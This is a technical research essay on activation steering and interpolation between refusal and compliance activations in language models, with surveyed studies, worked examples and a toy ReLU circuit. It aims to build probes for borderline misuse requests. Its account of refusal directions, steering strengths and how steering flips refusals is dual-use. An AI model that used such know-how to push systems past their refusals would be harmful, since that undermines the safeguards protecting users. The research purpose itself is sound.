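All these proofs concern exact equality, which even a negligible change breaks. Mishra and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for random vectors, which holds even if the vector is only a billionth of a unit long. Adding such a vector to an activation would almost surely make it unreachable by any prompt, but the model would write the same reply and a probe would give almost the same score. SipIt would still find the original prompt, because Nikolaou and colleagues prove that it tolerates any error smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

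Even natural activations can fail the test, because rounding can make a prompt's activations differ slightly when a computer processes it in a batch with other prompts instead of alone. Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt in batches, so they could not require a distance of zero. They counted a token as a match if it was far closer than the next closest token.

Rounding also undermines the proofs that interpolated activations are almost surely unreachable, because they assume an idealised model whose numbers have unlimited digits. An activation of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, so it has at most 2^65,536 possible values. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 contributes about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are possible activations, and some of those prompts must share an activation exactly. The line between two activations also contains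 only finitely many points that the computer can store, so the counting argument no longer rules any of them out. However, nearly all of the prompts in this count are gibberish, and the count gives no reason to think that any of them would produce a given midpoint.

Actual collisions seem to be rare at ordinary precision. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found none in prompts drawn from 100,000 texts, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits, and a few after rounding them to 4 bits. Long prompts are more vulnerable. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that the last-token activations of some pairs of different sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer, until they round to the same values. Mishra and colleagues repeated their search on a version of Llama with 4-bit weights and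 got similar results, but acknowledge that their theorems do not cover that version.

An unreachable activation can also have exactly the same effect as a prompt on part of the model. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, called values, from the tokens it reads. Suppose the last token of a request has weight 2 and value u, and an extra prompt token would have weight 1 and value w. Together they would add 2u + w to the weighted sum and 3 to the total weight. Editing the last token's activation so that its weight is 3 and its value is (2u + w)/3 adds the same amounts without the extra token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that such an edit exists under a condition on the head's weights. The proof covers a single layer and holds the other activations fixed, so it does not show that steering can reproduce a prompt's effect throughout the network.

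Other evidence suggests that unnaturalness is a matter of degree. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, generated random activations with the same averages and correlations as natural ones. They then ranked activations by how much a layer lengthened them. At the layers where this best separated the two kinds, a randomly chosen natural activation ranked above a randomly chosen synthetic one 96.5 to 99.7 per cent of the time. But as the synthetic activations passed through further layers of Llama, they began to grow at nearly the natural rate. These were random points, not mixtures of two prompts' activations, so interpolated points may be easier or harder to detect.

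The distance from a mixture to the nearest natural activation is at most |h_A − h_B| multiplied by λ or 1 − λ, whichever is smaller, because both endpoints are natural. The midpoint of the closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama's middle layer is within 0.065 of two real activations, nearer than any two prompts in their sample were to each other. The midpoint between a sonnet request and a gas recipe isn't guaranteed to be that close to a real activation. Both midpoints are almost surely unreachable in the idealised model, so a researcher can't use reachability to decide which is the better stand-in for a borderline request. The researcher would need a measure of closeness, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Their result rules out an interpolated point being the activation of the novelist's request about the locked bathroom, or of any other request, but the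 point could still resemble one closely enough for a probe to score them alike.

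## Whether the straight line passes through natural activations

An interpolated activation could be useful even if no prompt produces it exactly, provided it lies where a model's natural activations are dense. Natural activations concentrate in a thin, usually curved region called the activation manifold, so a straight line between two of them can pass outside it.

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal steps around a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre, just inside the circle. The midpoint from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. It is supposed to resemble Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is 0.81 from each of them and 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, so it isn't close to any day.

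For short lines, the gap between the midpoint and the curve is about c²/(8R), where c is the distance between the endpoints and R is the radius of the curve. Halving that distance cuts the gap to about a quarter. This is another reason to mix the two sides of a boundary pair rather than a sonnet request and a request for a gas recipe.

*PersonaManifold* (2026) suggests dividing the distance along the manifold by the straight-line distance to tell when the gap matters. On the weekday circle, this ratio is 1.03 for Monday and Tuesday and 1.38 for Monday and Thursday. When the ratio for a pair of personas is near 1, the straight and curved paths almost coincide. When it is high, the straight path crosses regions that contain no observed personas, where the paper reports incoherent behaviour. But measuring the distance along a manifold requires natural activations between the endpoints, which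 a dataset of only clear refusals and clear compliance doesn't provide.

### The length of a midpoint

A midpoint can also be unnatural because it is too short. If two activations both have length L and their cosine similarity is c, then:

length of the midpoint = L √((1 + c) / 2)

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares activations from different prompts and reports average cosines of about 0.8 for a Pythia model and about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model. For two activations of equal length, the typical midpoint would keep about 95 per cent of that length in Pythia and 77 per cent in the other two models. At a cosine of 0, it would keep 71 per cent.

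Midpoints are often almost as long as their endpoints because the activations at a given layer share a large common component, whatever the prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages GPT-2's activations for each type of token. The distance from these averages to their common centre is about 0.8 times the centre's length in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last layer. If the deviations from the centre are at right angles to it and to each other, midpoints are about 90 per cent as long as their endpoints in the early and middle layers, and 98 per cent at the last. Activations from prompts on one narrow subject can have even more in common. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which studies how a model represents 169 demographic groups, the activations are so well aligned that a typical midpoint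 would be about 97 per cent as long as its endpoints.

In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors of equal length are almost at right angles, so their midpoint has only about 71 per cent of that length. This suggests that having many dimensions moves midpoints away from the sphere on which activations roughly lie, although *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) argues that it keeps most interpolations close to the sphere. Midpoints stay close to it when activations share a common component.

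Even a midpoint nearly as long as the original activations may be unnatural. Suppose each activation is the sum of a common part of length 2 and an individual part of length 1, and the individual parts are at right angles to the common part and to each other. The cosine between two activations is then 0.8, and their midpoint is 95 per cent as long as either one. The common part is unchanged at the midpoint, but the individual part has shrunk to 0.71. The individual part holds everything that distinguishes one prompt from another, including whatever makes one of them harmful.

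*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models the individual part of each activation as random noise. Averaging n activations shrinks this noise by a factor of √n, or √2 for an even mixture of two. In many dimensions, such noise has nearly constant length, so natural activations would form a shell around their common centre, and every midpoint would fall in the hollow inside it. This would happen even for two harmless requests on a flat manifold. Real activations aren't random noise, and two prompts on the same subject share more than the common part, so their midpoint should shrink less.

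Rescaling the midpoint to its full length doesn't fix this. In the example, it would increase the common part from 2 to 2.11 but raise the individual part only to 0.75. Partial steering does better, because h + αv keeps nearly all of the individual part of h. Mixing two class averages does worse, because averaging has already removed most of the individual part.

### Steering through the days of the week

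The most direct test of straight against curved paths comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions with ordered answers, such as which day comes four days after Monday. Other questions asked for months, letters of the alphabet, or ages from 10 to 100. The experiment had these steps:

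1. Record the activation at the last token of each question, at layer 28 of the model's 32, and average the activations of all questions with the same answer. This gives one average for Monday, one for Tuesday, and so on.
2. Reduce the activations to 64 coordinates with PCA and fit a smooth curve that passes exactly through the averages in order. For days and months, the curve closes into a loop.
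3. Fit a second curve in the same way through the model's average output probabilities. This curve represents natural outputs.
4. Choose a start and an end, such as Tuesday and Friday, and mark 50 points along the activation curve and 50 along the straight line between the two averages.
5. Put each point into the model in place of the activation of an ordinary question, and record the probabilities it gives to each answer. Repeat this for 16 questions and up to 50 pairs of endpoints.

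To measure how unnatural an output is, they compare its probabilities p with the nearest point q on the curve of natural outputs:

distance = −ln(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They add it up over the 50 points of a path.

| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
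| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

*Total distance from natural outputs over 50 points. Lower is more natural.*

On average, the curve did 2.8 times better than the straight line. Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any single answer.

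The size of the totals also indicates how much of each line is unnatural. An even split between Monday and Thursday is about 0.35 from a confident answer of Monday, since −ln √0.5 = 0.35. The whole weekday total of 0.93 equals fewer than three such points out of 50, so most outputs on the straight weekday line must be close to natural. The unnatural ones are probably concentrated where the answer switches, which is the part of the path a researcher wants for borderline cases. The total for ages, 13.49, equals about 39 such points, so the outputs are unnatural along most of that line.

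The comparison isn't entirely fair to the straight line. At each point on the straight path, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation, but on the curved path they replaced only the 64 PCA coordinates and kept the rest of the question's own activation, which may explain some of the curve's advantage. They also fitted the curve through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight line from Monday to Thursday used neither.

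Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, repeated the four tasks with a path that a small network learned from the model's outputs, without being given the order of the days. Steering along this path replaced the whole activation, yet on weekdays and months it gave more natural outputs than both the straight line and the fitted curve, so full replacement can't be very harmful in itself. On letters and ages, it did not give the most natural outputs. They don't claim that a true smooth manifold exists, because their weekday data contain only 49 distinct questions, each in 21 wordings. A curve between such clusters is a useful approximation, but its points between Tuesday and Wednesday are interpolated too.

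Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, specifying a path of natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted curve much more closely than the straight line did. For weekdays, R² for agreement with the curve (1 is perfect) was 0.77 for the activations found by the search and 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, both were lower, at 0.47 and 0.24. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the model's behaviour and isn't an artefact of how they fitted it. But the search needs a target path, and for weekdays the targets came from real questions about every day of the week.

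Another of their experiments used a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along the straight line between two positions, the predicted car was blurred or in an ambiguous place, and then it jumped to its destination. Along the curve, the car drove up the hill. The midpoint of the two activations seems to have represented both positions at once rather than a position in between.

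### A midpoint that represents two beliefs

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found something similar with numbers in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number had roughly the right mean and spread. With the spread fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth, clearly bent curve.

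They then computed the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300, and steered the activations for 300 along this difference. When the predicted mean reached 500, the prediction was far too spread out. Steering along the fitted curve moved the mean to 500 and kept the spread near 100. An even blend of the two original predictions would have a mean of 500 and a spread of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. A wide prediction would therefore be expected if the steered activation partly represented both beliefs.

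But the model can also reach a wide prediction naturally. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through a list, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread grew and took about 300 tokens to settle back to 100. Until then, the model was uncertain about what the data represented. So although a wide prediction is wrong for a list of numbers around 500, it may be right for a list with conflicting evidence. Sarfati and colleagues did not test whether the steered activations resemble the ones during the switch.

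Borderline requests can be intermediate in the same two ways. A question about which household products are dangerous to combine, and why, might be moderately harmful, as 500 is a moderate number. The novelist's request about the locked bathroom is more like the list with conflicting evidence, because it could come from a writer or a poisoner. If a straight midpoint represents two readings at once, it may approximate the novelist's request better than the moderate question. No experiment has tested this on refusals.

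### What a bend does to a probe

If the manifold bends, mixtures leave part of a probe's weights undetermined. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with clear harmless requests at (−1, 0), clear harmful ones at (1, 0), and real borderline ones at (0, 1), where the curve is away from the straight line. A probe with weights (4, w₂) and b = 0 gives the clear cases scores of −4 and 4 and their midpoint a score of 0 for any w₂, but it gives the real borderline requests a score of w₂.

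The probe's probability of misuse for these requests is 0.88 if w₂ is 2 and 0.12 if w₂ is −2. We can't tell which value is better from the clear examples or any mixture of them, because they all have a second coordinate of zero. A penalty on large weights would set w₂ to 0, which is equivalent to assuming that the bulge is unrelated to harm. A handful of real borderline requests would be enough to show which value is better.

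Sarfati and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a probe at the model's first layer to separate a mean of 300 from a mean of 350. Its accuracy at separating other neighbouring means fell with distance along the curve, because the direction that separates neighbours changes as the curve bends. Joad and colleagues found little similarity between the main refusal direction and the direction towards over-refusals. This isn't evidence of a curve, since the two directions could also be unrelated in a flat space, but a bend of this kind might explain it.

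### Validity decay

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use the manifold to explain why steering fails at high strengths. They assume that later layers can make good use of an activation only if it is near the manifold, and they represent this by a validity factor D, between 0 and 1. With c, k and b as constants, the log-odds that the model favours a target concept at steering strength α are:

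log-odds = (c + kα) D(α) + b

When D is 1, this is the straight line of the belief-dynamics model. As D falls, the log-odds bend back towards b. If c is −3, k is 1.5 and b is 0, a strength of 6 would give log-odds of 6 with full validity but only 3 when D is 0.5. For positive strengths, they chose this formula for D:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₊)² / s)^(−q)

Here α₊ is the strength at which the steered activation is supposed to return to the manifold, and s and q control how quickly validity falls on either side of it. Negative strengths have their own three constants.

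Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions about psychopathy, scenarios about power-seeking, and ten other concepts. R² was above 0.95 in most settings. They fitted a similar formula to how well the model did its task regardless of the concept. Performance was best near a strength of zero and fell in both directions.

However, they never measured how far the steered activations were from the manifold. They inferred D from the same curves it is supposed to explain, and a formula with this many adjustable constants can fit many smooth curves. A simpler possible cause of the flattening at high strengths is that transformers rescale activations. Once the steering vector is much longer than the original activation, adding more of it barely changes the next layer's rescaled input, so the log-odds would level off even if there were no manifold.

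The formula also has the wrong shape for points between two natural activations. Where the manifold bends, a straight line between them starts on the manifold, leaves it and returns, so validity should be high at both ends and lowest somewhere in between. But for positive strengths, D has a single peak, so it can't dip between two high points. The formula may describe steering that goes too far, but it is of little use for describing partial steering. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have barely explored safety-critical content.

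### Convex regions

Research on convexity gives more reason to expect the straight line to pass through natural activations. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not in a ring. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that human concepts are convex regions, so that anything between two examples of a concept is also an example of it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) applies this idea to a vision model, proposing that it builds its representations from convex regions, each with a few typical examples at its extremes.

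*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found that convexity in vision transformers correlated with how well the models matched human behavioural data. This suggests that convexity is not just mathematically convenient, at least for pictures of objects.

If the activations that lead to refusal formed one convex region, and those that lead to compliance formed another that filled the rest of the space, the boundary between them would be flat. Any straight line from a refusal to a compliance would cross it exactly once, so a search along the line could not find the wrong crossing.

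Continuity guarantees that a straight line from refusal to compliance crosses the boundary at least once, but neural networks don't guarantee that it crosses only once. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that, in networks built from simple piecewise-linear units, the region for one class is a union of flat-sided pieces, and that two layers are enough to produce a region in separate parts. If refusals had such a region, the line could go from refusal to compliance, back to refusal and then to compliance again, crossing the boundary three times.

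Convexity and the weekday results are also compatible, because they concern different regions. In the circle example, the points at which the model answers "Monday" could form a convex wedge, with the natural activations for Monday only along its curved edge. A straight line between two of those activations stays in the wedge, so the model keeps answering "Monday", but the line passes through points the model never normally produces. A convexity test that checks only the class would count this as a success, which is enough for someone who wants to know the class but not for someone who wants a natural activation to train a probe on.

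### Whether refusal has an ordered middle

Tuesday and Wednesday lie between Monday and Thursday, and a 40-year-old is between 30 and 50. Researchers can write questions with those answers, so they know what a path should pass through. Refusal has no agreed intermediate values. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal among the more abstract concepts that future work should test. One search of preprints up to late 2026 found no study that fits a curve between compliance and refusal, though it could easily have missed one.

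We could order requests by how much usable detail the answer would contain, starting with which products are dangerous together, then why, then how much of each and how long it takes. We could also order them by how likely the person is to mean harm, or by how often the model refuses. These orders can disagree, since a toxicologist with a good reason to ask for exact amounts may be less likely to mean harm than an angry neighbour who asks a vague question.

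If detail and intent both matter, the activations in the middle form a surface rather than a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted surfaces to activations from random walks on a five-by-five grid with a word at each position. Steering along one axis of the grid changed the model's position on that axis and left its position on the other nearly unchanged. They had activations for all 25 positions, but a similar surface for refusals would need groups of requests at many combinations of detail and intent, and most of those requests would be borderline and therefore scarce. It could still be worth collecting a modest number of real borderline requests to anchor a curve or surface, which a researcher could then use to create many more borderline cases.

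Evidence on the geometry of refusal is mixed. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and Miehling (2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and any one of several directions worked about equally well, but even five were not enough for refusals in general. The safety result is encouraging because a single direction is simple to move along. But each of those directions gives a different midpoint, and reliably controlling whether the model refuses doesn't show that any of the midpoints is a natural activation.

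The weekday score would not help to choose between the midpoints. With seven possible answers, an even split between Monday and Thursday stands out because the model rarely produces it. If the only outcomes are refusing and complying, the curve of natural outputs runs from near-certain compliance to near-certain refusal and includes every split in between. Each midpoint would then get a perfect score unless it made the model produce something else, such as gibberish. The score could become useful again if it distinguished more kinds of reply, such as a full answer, a partial answer, a question about the user's purpose, and a refusal, but someone would still have to decide which of those belong in the middle and in what order.

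## How the model behaves at interpolated points

The model refuses half the time at the point where a line from a refusal's activations to a compliance's activations crosses the refusal boundary. Very different sets of replies can produce this rate, and some don't resemble what the model writes for a real borderline request.

### Different replies with the same average

Suppose a researcher moves the activation of the novelist's request until the average reply is halfway between a refusal and a full answer, and then samples 100 replies. The model might refuse outright in 50 of them and give the products, amounts and timing in the other 50. All 100 replies might instead name the dangerous products but leave out the amounts. Or some replies might be gibberish, and the average would then depend on how the researcher scored them.

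If a refusal scores 0, a half-answer 0.5 and a full answer 1, the first two sets of replies both average 0.5. Their variances (the average squared distance from the mean) differ:

50 refusals and 50 full answers: (50 × 0.5² + 50 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.25

100 half-answers: (100 × 0²) / 100 = 0

If replies are scored from 0 to 1 and their mean score is m, the variance is at most m(1 − m), and it reaches that maximum only if every reply is a full refusal or a full answer. The variance divided by m(1 − m) therefore measures how all-or-nothing the replies are, and it can be compared across prompts with different means.

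Many experiments report only a refusal rate, which depends on how they count partial answers. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) distinguishes direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. A partially compliant reply gives general information that the user can't act on, without saying that the model is declining. The paper's user study counts such replies as refusals, while Weidener and colleagues count them separately. Their 19 models refused 33.6 per cent of the borderline protein-design requests in RefusalBench. Including the softer replies, which are mostly partial compliance, raises the figure to 50.3 per cent.

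Gibberish is a particular problem for steered models. StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, scores a refusal 0 and any other reply by how specific and convincing it is. Under its instructions, a reply with no relevant content also counts as a refusal. A steered model that wrote gibberish half the time and full answers otherwise would therefore get the same scores as one that refused half the time and answered fully otherwise.

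*Look Before You Steer* (2026), which steers models towards refusal, filters out broken replies before counting. It removes a reply if it has fewer than five tokens, if it repeats one token more than 15 times in a row, or if its average log-probability under the unsteered model is below −5 per token, roughly a probability of 1 in 148 for a typical token. The filter would also remove a bare "No.", which is a valid refusal, and would keep fluent text on the wrong subject.

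### Real prompts with mixed replies

A model's replies to the same harmful request can vary even without any intervention on its activations. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each. A judging model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts received more than one label, but only 7 to 12 per cent had fewer than 16 of their 20 replies with the same label.

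Larsen gives the counts for three unstable prompts. The last two columns of the table give partial answers half credit.

| Request | Refusals | Partial answers | Full answers | Mean score | Share of maximum variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted content | 2 | 11 | 7 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Harmful instructions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Copyrighted passage | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The model refused the last request exactly half the time and gave a full answer only three times. All three prompts fall between the two extremes, with some variation from run to run and many partial answers. If the model only ever refused or answered in full at an interpolated point, its mix of replies would not match that for any of these prompts.

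Some of the variation has other causes. The 20 replies come from four temperature settings, and even at temperature 0, where a model should give the same reply each time, the labels changed for 5 to 12 per cent of prompts. Larsen attributes this to rounding and inconsistent judging. The unstable prompts are also unevenly spread across topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89 per cent of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. A collection of this model's unstable prompts would therefore contain many requests for song lyrics and book passages, but few prompts that would help train a probe for dangerous chemistry.

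Replies from reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they reply, can vary in a more all-or-nothing way. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four such models each write five chains of thought per prompt and five replies from each chain, for up to 25 replies per prompt. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, on which 0.5 typically means that a reply engages with the topic but consists largely of caveats.

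One prompt asked which phrases or actions might unintentionally trigger feelings of self-harm. When GPT-OSS-20B continued from two of the prompt's five chains, every reply scored 1, and when it continued from the other three, every reply scored 0, for an average of 0.4. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose this prompt because the chain determined the outcome, so the example doesn't show how common such cases are.

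In a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain of thought could determine the outcome. For a request about identity theft, replies averaged 0.98 when the chain began with the model trying to work out how someone might do it, but all 15 replies scored 0 when it began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do it. All these runs had the same activation at the end of the prompt. For a request like this, interpolating there can change the odds of each opening sentence, but the outcome depends on which one the model samples.

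This also affects how many replies a researcher needs. If the chain determines the outcome, 25 replies from five chains carry little more information than five replies. A refusal rate near 50 per cent would then have a standard error of about 22 percentage points, compared with 10 for 25 independent replies. In GPT-OSS-20B, the chain determined nearly all of the variation in scores, with an average standard deviation of 0.045 for a given prompt and 0.003 once the chain was fixed.

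When computing refusal directions, Yamaguchi and colleagues discarded inconsistent prompts, keeping a prompt only if at least 80 per cent of its scores were below 0.2 or at least 80 per cent were above 0.8. This filter is sensible for finding a clean direction, but it removed the real mixed cases, whose activations would have shown whether such cases lie anywhere near the middle of the direction.

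### Stable regions

Points with mixed replies may also occupy a very small part of the line. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, from 2024, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues measured how a model's output changes between two prompts. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters:

1. Run both prompts and record the activations h_A and h_B at the last token, after the first layer.
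2. Run the first prompt again, but replace that activation with (1 − λ)h_A + λh_B. Do this for 50 evenly spaced values of λ from 0 to 1.
3. Record the activation at the same token after the last layer, which determines the next-token probabilities. Measure its distance from the one in the unaltered run, as a fraction of the distance at λ = 1.

Two prompts described a house at the end of the street, one ending in "was very" and the other in "was in". As λ rose, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For another pair, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. Each curve shows change as a fraction of that pair's total change, so a straight line can still represent a small change. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, where small changes have little effect on the output,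 and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions while similar ones probably share one.

They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models gave almost straight lines. When they interpolated after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

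Later work explains why the seventh layer gave smoother curves. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, found that in GPT-2 Large the sharpness of the jump depends mainly on how many layers come after the interpolation. Each of these layers flattens the ends of the curve a little more and steepens the middle. When they held the outputs of the MLP steps constant along the line, the flat stretches disappeared. Holding the attention outputs constant made little difference.

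A simple example shows how quickly this adds up across layers. Suppose t is the position between the two endpoints, and each layer changes it to 3t² − 2t³, an S-curve that leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are. A point that starts at 0.4 is at 0.35 after one layer, 0.28 after two and 0.03 after five. Only points that start between about 0.487 and 0.513 are still between 0.4 and 0.6 after five layers.

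A probe at the layer where the researcher mixes two activations reads the mixture directly, and its score changes evenly along the line between them. If the researcher inserts the mixture at an early layer and the probe reads a much later one, the layers in between may move a 40 per cent mixture almost all the way to one endpoint. The soft label of 0.4 would then be attached to an activation that looks like an ordinary example of one class.

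The exception for Gemma may not hold generally. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) report flat stretches in Gemma-2-9B and five other models in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated each activation towards a chosen direction instead of mixing two prompts, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one.

They also compared directions for single concepts, such as wealth or gender, with even combinations of two. If x and y are the distances moved along two directions, and x₁ and y₁ are the distances at which each alone would end the flat stretch, the combinations that end it satisfy:

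(x / x₁)^p + (y / y₁)^p = 1

With p = 2, this is an ellipse, and a combination works as well as either direction alone. The measured value for wealth and gender was p = 2.4. If the two directions are equally effective, an even combination then has to go about 6 per cent further for the same effect. A refusal vector that combines separate directions for harm and refusal might need a slightly higher strength for the same reason, but the correction is small and refusal was not tested.

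### What to expect from boundary pairs

The two prompts in a boundary pair may lie in different stable regions even though they share a subject. The output jumped between "was very" and "was in" even though both followed identical text, presumably because they call for different next words. If the model refuses one prompt in a boundary pair and answers the other, the output should jump somewhere on the line between them, and only a narrow range of mixing weights should give mixed replies. If the model treats both prompts alike, the output may change gradually, but the line might never reach the boundary. In either case, λ = 0.5 is not a good guess, so the researcher has to search for the right value for each pair, as with steering strength.

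Janiak and colleagues tested next-word predictions in ordinary prose, and their method would need changing to test refusals. They replaced only the last token's activation, so the model could still attend to the rest of the first prompt. In a chat model, the last tokens before the reply are formatting tokens that are the same for every request. After one layer they contain little information about what the user wants, so replacing them would probably have very little effect. A researcher would have to interpolate in a later layer, after attention has moved information about the request into those tokens. Fewer layers would follow, so the jump should be less sharp.

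They also report that a line between two dissimilar prompts typically crosses only one boundary. If cautious partial answers have a separate stable region, a straight line from a refusal to a full answer could easily miss it. At the crossing, the only uncertainty might be whether the reply begins with "I'm sorry" or "Sure", and the sampled opening would shape the rest. The replies would then be either full refusals or full answers, whereas real borderline prompts often get partial answers. Nobody has tested this on refusals, although the jumps between weekdays are a similar failure.

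The nearest evidence on refusals comes from Finlayson and colleagues, who measured how much a group of layers in Llama 3 8B Instruct spreads nearby activations apart. They call an area a basin if the layers spread activations less there than in the surrounding areas, and the areas between basins act as barriers. They found two basins along the refusal direction, one containing activations from an answer about why the sky is blue and the other containing activations from a refusal to explain how to poison someone.

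Finlayson and colleagues then moved a single activation, at the first token of the reply about the sky, into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the later tokens of its reply fell in the refusal basin without further steering. This fits the idea that the start of a reply determines the rest, but the demonstration uses only two requests. They aimed for the bottom of the basin, where steering should be most reliable, whereas a researcher looking for borderline cases would aim for the barrier, where the layers push activations apart most strongly.

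Their experiment on languages suggests that the location of the basins affects behaviour. They steered Llama from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each activation so that the steered activation landed in the Chinese basin. On general web text, the model's most likely next token was Chinese 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent for the best fixed strength.

A midpoint also may not behave like the activation of a real borderline prompt. Finlayson and colleagues found barriers between pairs of natural activations but not between pairs of synthetic ones with the same averages and correlations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), synthetic activations likewise lacked the flat surroundings that real ones have. The activation of a real borderline prompt might lie in a stable region, where a small change would leave the mixture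 of replies much the same, whereas at a midpoint between two regions, a small change could turn nearly all the replies into refusals. Neither experiment used midpoints between refusals and compliances, so this remains a guess.

### A hidden pathway in a toy circuit

So far the concern has been that an interpolated point gives the wrong replies. It can also give the expected reply for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, built a tiny circuit by hand to show how. An activation has four numbers, and three units read it:

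unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so a unit is silent unless its input is above zero. The circuit adds up the three units and chooses class A if the total is positive and class B if it is zero. We can think of A as refusing and B as answering. Only four activations occur naturally, two in each class. Subtracting the class averages gives the steering vector from B to A:

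v = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5)

| Activation | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ + v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

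Steering moves both class-B activations to class A, as intended. For B₂ it works through unit 1, which also detects A₁. For B₁ it works only through unit 3, a hidden pathway that is inactive on all four natural activations. Someone who looked only at the decision would conclude that v reproduces what makes an activation belong to class A, which is false for B₁.

Partial steering does not avoid the problem. At strength α, the inputs to the three units for B₁ + αv are:

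unit 1: 0.25α − 0.5

unit 2: 0.5α − 0.5

unit 3: 1.5α − 1

For strengths up to 1, the first two never rise above zero. The third does once α is greater than 2/3, so the decision flips there, solely because of the hidden pathway. For B₂, the input to unit 1 is 0.25α, and the decision flips as soon as there is any steering. At half strength, B₁ is still firmly in class B, while B₂ has already changed class.

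### Why mixing cannot wake a silent unit

Mixing real activations gives a different result in the same circuit. The mixture of B₁ and A₁ is (λ, 0, 1, 0), which gives unit 3 an input of λ − 1. This input never exceeds zero for mixing weights up to 1. The other pairs behave similarly.

| Start | Change | Input to unit 3 | Class A above | Unit responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | steering along v | 1.5α − 1 | α = 2/3 | 3 |
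| B₁ | mixing with A₁ | λ − 1 | λ = 2/3 | 1 |
| B₁ | mixing with A₂ | λ − 1 | λ = 1/2 | 2 |
| B₂ | steering along v | 1.5α − 2 | α = 0 | 1 |
| B₂ | mixing with A₁ | 2λ − 2 | λ = 0 | 1 |
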